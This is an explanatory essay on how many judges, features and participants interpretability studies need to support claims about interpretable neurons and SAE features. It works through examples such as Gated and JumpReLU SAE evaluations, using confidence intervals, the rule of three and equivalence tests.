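| Rating a label against top examples | Other judges' verdicts | Labels that don't fit even the strongest activations | Labels that are too broad, and other meanings in weaker activations or other datasets |
| Marking which new texts fit the label | The feature's activations | Labels that are too broad or too narrow | What the feature does to the output |
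| Predicting behaviour with and without an explanation | The model's behaviour | Whether the explanation helps people predict | Explanations that predict well but describe the wrong mechanism |
| Adding shuffled or broadened labels | The researchers' knowledge of which labels are wrong | Judges or designs that accept too much | Whether the original labels are right |
| Adding random directions or a randomised network | Results for the real features | Patterns that don't depend on what the network learned | Which individual labels are wrong |

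### One judge or thirty?

A single judge who sees the right texts can be more informative than a large panel that sees only top examples. Suppose a feature fires on texts about football, but its label is "sport". Its 20 strongest texts are all about football. Thirty judges who rate the label against those texts will all accept it, but they would also have accepted "football", so their verdicts provide no evidence about which label is right.

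Now suppose one judge reads 40 new texts and marks whether each one fits the label, without knowing that the feature fires on 20 of them. The judge makes a mistake on 13 percent of texts. The table shows how many of the 40 marks would match the feature's activations on average if 2 percent of random texts are about other sports.

| Texts on which the feature is silent | Judges | Matches for "football" | Matches for "sport" |
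|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random texts | 1 | 34.8 | 34.5 |
| 20 texts about other sports | 1 | 34.8 | 20.0 |
| 20 texts about other sports | Majority of 3 | 38.1 | 20.0 |

With random texts, even this design can't distinguish the labels. With texts about tennis or swimming, one judge is enough, because the gap is about 15 matches, while one judge's score typically varies by only about two. Two more judges make the result a little clearer, but the choice of texts matters much more. Because the researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, a score of 20 out of 40 doesn't mean that "sport" is wrong half the time in ordinary text.

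Researchers can find texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature, even if they don't yet know that the feature responds only to football. They can list things that the label covers but the top examples don't, collect or write texts about them, and run those texts through the network. If the feature doesn't activate on reports about tennis, swimming and cycling, the label is too broad. Human judges then only need to confirm that the reports are about sport, which one or two can do.

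## Which claims can a small human study support?

Whether a panel is large enough depends on how far the claim goes beyond the people and features in the study. The claim "these explanations help engineers" needs more judges than "this feature responds to DNA" because it covers many people who weren't in the study. The table lists five common claims, roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

| Claim | What the study infers | Weakest step | What it needs |
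|---|---|---|---|
| Some features are interpretable | Nothing beyond the cases it shows | Whether each case is genuine | One careful judge, if the network's activations can confirm the verdicts |
| Most features are interpretable | What the other features are like | The judges' standard | About five judges and at least 30 random features |
| One method's features are more interpretable | How other features from both methods compare | A preference that judges have for one method | One to three judges for a huge gap, several judges and hundreds of features for a small one |
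| Two methods' features are equally interpretable | That no important difference exists | Missing a real difference | Hundreds of features per method, and controls that judges should reject |
| Explanations help people | How other users would do | Whether the participants resemble the users | About 64 people per group for a medium-sized effect |

### Some features are interpretable

Researchers who make an existence claim can show their best examples, but the more features they search, the more likely it is that one looks good by luck. Suppose a judge reads each feature's label and predicts whether the feature fires on each of ten new texts. A judge who guessed by coin toss would get all ten right for about one feature in 1,024, or about four of the 4,096 features in Bricken and colleagues' SAE. With 20 texts per feature, the chance of even one perfect score across all 4,096 features would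 be only 0.4 percent. Researchers who choose an example for its high score should therefore test it again on new texts.

Some evidence hardly depends on who judges it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts. One is a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and the other is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. This one neuron is enough to show that a neuron can respond to unrelated subjects and still promote the same word. A second judge would add little, because anyone can see that the word is the same.

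Psychologists have a long tradition of studying a few people thoroughly. In *Small is beautiful*, Smith and Little (2018) defend these small-N designs, in which a few participants each complete many trials. Hermann Ebbinghaus tested only himself to work out how quickly people forget, and Gustav Fechner was largely his own subject for his law relating sensation to stimulus strength. Both knew exactly what they were looking for, yet their results have held up for more than a century. Smith and Little admit that such examples are selective, since people remember the old studies that turned out to be right.

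Vision science offers better evidence because small samples are still normal there. Its papers often report on two or three observers, many of them lab members, and Smith and Little see no sign that the field has more trouble replicating its results. They attribute this to precise measurement, strong theories and tight experimental control. A typical study measures a threshold, such as the faintest contrast a person can detect, which varies little between observers.

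Marking which texts fit a label nearly meets these conditions, because competent readers should mostly agree. People differ much more when they rate how plausible a label is, so an existence claim based on those ratings needs a panel of judges.

Even small-N researchers rarely stop at one case. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* explains that they treat each individual as a separate experiment and replicate it with further individuals. In clinical research, a "single-case" study typically has around six participants, according to *Single-Case Experimental Designs to Evaluate Novel Technology-Based Health Interventions*. In an interpretability study, each feature is a separate experiment. If a judge tested six features on many texts each, the results would be solid support for an existence claim.

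The same evidence can't show that something doesn't exist. If a team examines 300 features out of a million and finds none that tracks deception, thousands of the remaining features could still track it.

### Most features are interpretable

A claim about the share of interpretable features needs a random sample. If a judge accepts 24 of 30 random features, the estimate is 80 percent, and an exact 95 percent interval runs from 61 to 92 percent. This interval is too wide to tell a good SAE from a mediocre one, but it supports the claim that most features are interpretable. Even 21 acceptances out of 30 would put the lower limit just above half.

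The usual approximations break down when a judge accepts everything, because they give an interval with no width. The rule of three solves this. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures among n features is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) report a result of this kind. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight neurons per layer to be active at a time, so that each neuron would have to specialise. They then displayed texts that activated 20 randomly chosen neurons at several levels, and found a specific concept for each neuron. One neuron responds to planning verbs such as "brainstorm", another to the moral at the end of a story, and a third to loud noises.

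The rule of three gives an upper limit of 15 percent on the failure rate, and the exact calculation gives 14 percent. The model has 8,192 neurons in each of its five layers, so the sample is compatible with more than 5,000 uninterpretable neurons. As far as sampling goes, it is safe to conclude that most neurons in this model are interpretable, but not that all of them are.

The results were less perfect in an automated test on 100 random neurons. A language model read each neuron's description and correctly sorted 86.6 percent of texts by whether the neuron was active or silent. The figure was 66.7 percent for neurons in an equally wide model without the limit on active neurons. The errors could come from the neurons, the descriptions or the language model that did the sorting.

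All these intervals assume that the verdicts are correct. Suppose 60 percent of features are truly clear. A generous judge accepts 95 percent of the clear features and half of the unclear ones, while a strict judge accepts 80 percent and 10 percent, respectively. The generous judge reports that 77 percent of features are interpretable, and the strict judge reports 52 percent. Neither judge would discover this discrepancy by working alone, however many features they judged.

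Control items can reveal part of the problem. If a judge accepts a share s of clear features and a share f of unclear ones, then

true share = (share accepted − f) / (s − f)

For the generous judge this is (0.77 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.60, and for the strict one it is (0.52 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.60. Researchers can estimate f by mixing in random directions, and s by including features whose meaning they have confirmed by other means, such as the formula for DNA. For the generous judge, dividing by 0.45 more than doubles any sampling error in the share accepted, and errors in s and f add to that. The correction fails if the random directions are easier to reject than real unclear features.

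Without good controls, the only way to learn how much judges' standards vary is to use more judges. Suppose three judges rate the same features and accept 70, 80 and 90 percent. Their average is 80 percent, but a 95 percent interval for the average of all similar judges runs from 55 percent to the maximum of 100, because three people provide a very poor estimate of how much judges differ. Five judges with the same spread would narrow the interval to between 68 and 92 percent. This is why the table lists about five judges, though adding judges does not remove the uncertainty from the choice of features.

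The claim that most features are interpretable allows for some error, unlike an exact percentage. It would still be true if the generous judge's figure of 77 percent should really be 60.

Claims about rare failures require many cases and very accurate judges. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. By the rule of three, a study would have to examine 300 cases and find no such failures to support an upper limit of 1 percent. If the true rate is 1 percent, a judge who wrongly sees two concepts in 2 percent of the other cases would report a rate of about 3 percent.

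### What does "90 percent of neurons" mean?

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers believe. One of its figures has attracted particular attention. In the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. (The poles are a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately.)

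Cammarata bases these figures on "preliminary audits" and presents the essay as a working hypothesis. In a footnote, he adds that about 97 percent of neurons in sets examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures when judged by their strong activations, but he describes these sets as relatively small samples. He included a number partly because early readers felt lost without one.

The definition of a job probably matters more than sampling error. If a judge counts two related jobs as one, the share rises from 90 to 97 percent with no change in the evidence. This increase is about as large as the sampling error in an audit of 100 random poles, where a result of 90 percent would have an interval of 82 to 95 percent. A larger audit would reduce the sampling error but not the disagreement over what counts as one job.

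Judgments also depend on how far down the range of activation a judge looks. The essay describes a neuron for the Titanic whose weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. One judge might count these as a single function, while another might count three. Some of the neuron's apparently unrelated activations occurred where the next word was "boat". The analysis tool missed this pattern because it covered only earlier words, and a panel using the same tool would have missed it too.

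Cammarata acknowledges most of this and says that the precise number depends on such choices. So the 90 percent is best read as a rough estimate under one person's or one team's definition. To support a firm claim about the share of neurons, the team would need a written rule for what counts as one job, and several people outside Goodfire to apply it to the same random neurons. The essay's main point would hold if their results ranged from 80 to 95 percent, but would be in doubt if some of them got 50 percent.

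*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, relies less on people's judgment of what belongs together. It traces which other neurons drive each neuron in a different Qwen model and which ones use its output, then groups the neuron's activations by the role they play. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest. Given a description of a neuron, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is useful evidence that the descriptions are informative, but comparing against random text rarely reveals that a description is too broad.

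Even a solid 90 percent would be the share of neurons that have a recognisable job, not the share of the model that researchers understand. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand (2026)*, a news report on the essay, quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models. His estimate covers everything a model does with its neurons, so it doesn't contradict the 90 percent figure.

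### One method is better than another

A small study can support a comparison between two methods more easily than an estimate of a share, because a judge's leniency affects both methods equally. For example, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Gated SAEs produce more interpretable features than standard SAEs. Gated SAEs determine whether a feature is active separately from estimating how strongly it is active.

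The study covered SAEs from several layers and three sites in each of two language models. For Pythia-2.8B, five judges each rated one feature from every SAE, for a total of 150 features. For Gemma-7B, seven judges rated 192 features, with one judge rating two per SAE and the others one. The judges saw the features in random order and didn't know which SAE, site or layer each came from, except that they rated one Gemma-7B site separately because of a technical problem. For each feature, they wrote an explanation if they could find one, then rated whether the feature was interpretable as "yes", "maybe" or "no".

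The researchers paired each rating of a Gated feature with the same judge's rating of a standard feature from the same site and layer, which gave 171 pairs. They scored the answers as 2, 1 and 0.

| | Pairs | Average advantage of Gated SAEs | 90% interval | p-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 75 | – | −0.07 to 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-7B | 96 | – | −0.04 to 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Both | 171 | 0.13 | 0 to 0.26 | 0.060 |

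An advantage of 0.13 would result if 13 features in a hundred moved up one step, for example from "maybe" to "yes". Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the Gated features are at least comparable in interpretability, but that they can't definitively say the features are more interpretable.

This reading is fair. The study tested for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.12, with a corresponding 95 percent interval from roughly −0.02 to 0.28.

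The study was also too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.08, so if the true advantage is 0.13, a study of this size would reach significance only about half the time. For an 80 percent chance, it would have needed around 390 pairs.

The pairs are noisy because each one compares two different features. Using the same judge for both removes differences in leniency, and using the same site and layer removes differences between parts of the network, but one feature may still happen to be much clearer than the other. Rating more features would reduce this noise. Only one judge rated each feature. Having several judges rate each one would reduce the noise less, although it would have shown how often they agreed.

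Pairing also doesn't remove a judge's preference for one method. Blinding prevented the judges from deliberately favouring Gated SAEs, but the two methods' features may look different. For instance, standard SAEs tend to have many weak activations that Gated SAEs filter out. If a judge finds tidier features more convincing, the Gated ones will score higher whether or not their explanations are more accurate.

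The data can't show how much judges differ in such preferences. Most judges rated only 12 or 15 pairs per model, so one judge's average difference has a standard error of nearly 0.3, more than twice the effect. The interval also seems to treat the 171 pairs as independent, although at most twelve people took part. If preferences vary between judges, the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

A very large difference needs far less evidence. If one judge scores four features and four neurons, the probability that every feature scores higher than every neuron by chance is only 1 in 70. So the gap in *Towards Monosemanticity*, a median of 12 for features against 0 for neurons, is convincing even with a single judge. If that judge had scored every feature five points too high and every neuron five points too low, the correct median for features would still be two points higher.

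With a gap that large, a study would also need only a few judges to show that other judges agree. If three judges found gaps of 10, 11 and 12 points, the 95 percent interval for the average judge's gap would run from about 8.5 to 13.5 points. If six judges all favoured the same method, that would be enough to establish the direction of the gap, even if the study didn't measure its size.

None of this makes comparisons between studies reliable. Cammarata contrasts the 90 percent in his essay with the median score of 0 that Bricken and colleagues gave to neurons in 2023, and with an OpenAI project from the same year that found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the improvement to better tools and more modern models. That may be right, but the judges, the criteria and the type of score also changed, and the effects of those changes don't cancel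 out. To separate these explanations, the same people could use the same tools to judge neurons from the 2023 model and from Qwen3-32B, without knowing which model each neuron came from.

### Two methods are equally good

Researchers often want to show that a new method does no harm. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which sets a feature's activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct a model's activations at least as accurately as Gated SAEs and as TopK SAEs, which keep only a fixed number of the strongest activations. The researchers also wanted to check that this accuracy didn't reduce interpretability.

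The paper compared three types of SAE, using 27 of each, all trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B. Five judges each rated one feature from each of the 81 SAEs, in random order, and said whether it mostly had a single meaning ("yes", "maybe" or "no"). That gave 405 ratings, or 135 for each type. The three types received similar ratings, and the paper concludes that their features are similarly interpretable.

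Similar scores can also mean that the study was too small to find a difference. Suppose a study collected 135 ratings for each of two types of feature, and judges said yes 60 percent of the time for both. The 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about -12 to +12 percentage points. If the true shares were 60 and 70 percent, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about 40 percent of the time.

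The paper's automated test shows that small differences may exist. The researchers had a language model explain 1,000 features from each of 154 SAEs and predict their activations. With so many features, they found a small but notable improvement from Gated to JumpReLU SAEs, although features within each type varied much more than the averages differed between types. This result is compatible with the human ratings, which were far too few to detect a difference of that size.

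To support a claim of no important difference, researchers can use an equivalence test:

1. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, which is the largest difference that they would be willing to ignore.
2. They calculate a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference between the methods.
3. They conclude that the methods are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin on both sides of zero.

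The interval is 90 percent because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests, each at the usual 5 percent level, to check that the new method is neither much worse nor much better.

With an ordinary test, a small study can easily find no difference between two methods, because wide confidence intervals nearly always include zero. An equivalence test avoids this problem because wide intervals make the study fail. The table shows how many ratings each method needs for an 80 percent chance of passing the equivalence test, if the methods are truly equal and judges accept 60 percent of features from both.

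| Margin (percentage points) | Ratings per method |
|---|---|
| 20 | About 100 |
| 15 | About 180 |
| 10 | About 410 |
| 5 | About 1,640 |

With 135 ratings per type, the JumpReLU study could reasonably have tested a margin of about 20 points. At a margin of 10 points, it would have passed only if the acceptance rates were almost identical.

In the Gated SAE study, whether the two kinds of SAE count as equivalent depends on the margin. The 90 percent interval ran from 0 to 0.26, so they would count as equivalent with a margin of 0.3 on the 0-to-2 scale but not with a margin of 0.2. The lower end of the interval is 0, so the data are hard to reconcile with the Gated features being noticeably worse. Researchers who want to show only that a new method is no worse can check just that end, with a non-inferiority test. The phrase "at least comparable" therefore has better support than the p-value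 of 0.060 might suggest.

The margin should depend on how the researchers would use the result. A team might accept 10 percent fewer interpretable features if JumpReLU SAEs were much more accurate, but if the accuracy were about the same, even 5 percent fewer could be a reason to choose another type of SAE. Researchers should also set the margin before seeing the results, because choosing a margin of 0.3 after seeing an interval that ends at 0.26 would prove nothing.

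Careless judging makes equivalence easier to show. If judges answer at random for 40 percent of features, a true difference of 15 points shrinks to 9 and could fall within an equivalence margin of 10. Judges who answered everything at random would find all methods equal. An equivalence study therefore needs some features known to be worse, to show that its judges could have detected a difference. The JumpReLU paper included such a control in its automated test, where an SAE with random weights scored markedly worse than the trained ones. A human panel could rate features from the same random SAE, mixed in with the others.

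### Explanations help people

To claim that explanations help engineers find faults in a model, a study needs enough engineers to represent the rest.

A simple design gives explanations to one group and not to another, then compares how well they do. The required number of people depends on the effect size d, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within a group. For an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5 percent level, each group needs about

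n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16/d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent.

| Effect | d | Example, if times vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 2 minutes faster | 400 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 5 minutes faster | 64 |
| Large | 0.8 | 8 minutes faster | 25 |

Studies with yes-or-no outcomes usually need more people. If half of the engineers find the fault without explanations and 65 percent find it with them, a study needs about 170 engineers in each group to detect the difference.

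A study with five people per group has a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is about two standard deviations or larger. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find, as *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* points out. With ten people per group and a true effect of 0.5 standard deviations, fewer than one study in five would reach significance. Those studies would all report an effect of at least 0.94, nearly twice the real one, because no smaller effect is significant with so few people.

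A study needs far fewer people if each person works both with and without explanations. If a person's two results correlate at 0.5, about 32 people in total can replace the 128 in two separate groups. Each person needs different faults to find each time, and half of them should start with the explanations, since people improve with practice. Either design needs several faults, because if everyone looks for the same one, the study may only show that the explanation of that fault was good.

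Sample size matters less if the participants are the wrong people. Peters and Carman identified 152 user studies that claimed to test only lay users. In 107 of these studies, they found no evidence that the researchers had asked participants about their technical background, which matters because people who know about AI respond differently to explanations. Sixty-four crowd workers per group would be a respectable sample for a claim about the public, but testing them wouldn't show whether the explanations help engineers find faults.

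When suitable people are scarce, a small-N design is a reasonable alternative. For example, six safety engineers could each examine 40 faulty models, with explanations for a random half of them. If one engineer finds 16 of 20 faults with explanations and 8 of 20 without, that is fairly strong evidence that the explanations help that engineer. If all six show a similar gain, most engineers like them would probably benefit too, although six people are too few to estimate precisely how much.

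Peters and Carman suggest reporting results in the past tense and naming the group studied, because "the engineers in our study found more faults with explanations" describes only that group, while "explanations help users find faults" is a claim about users in general.
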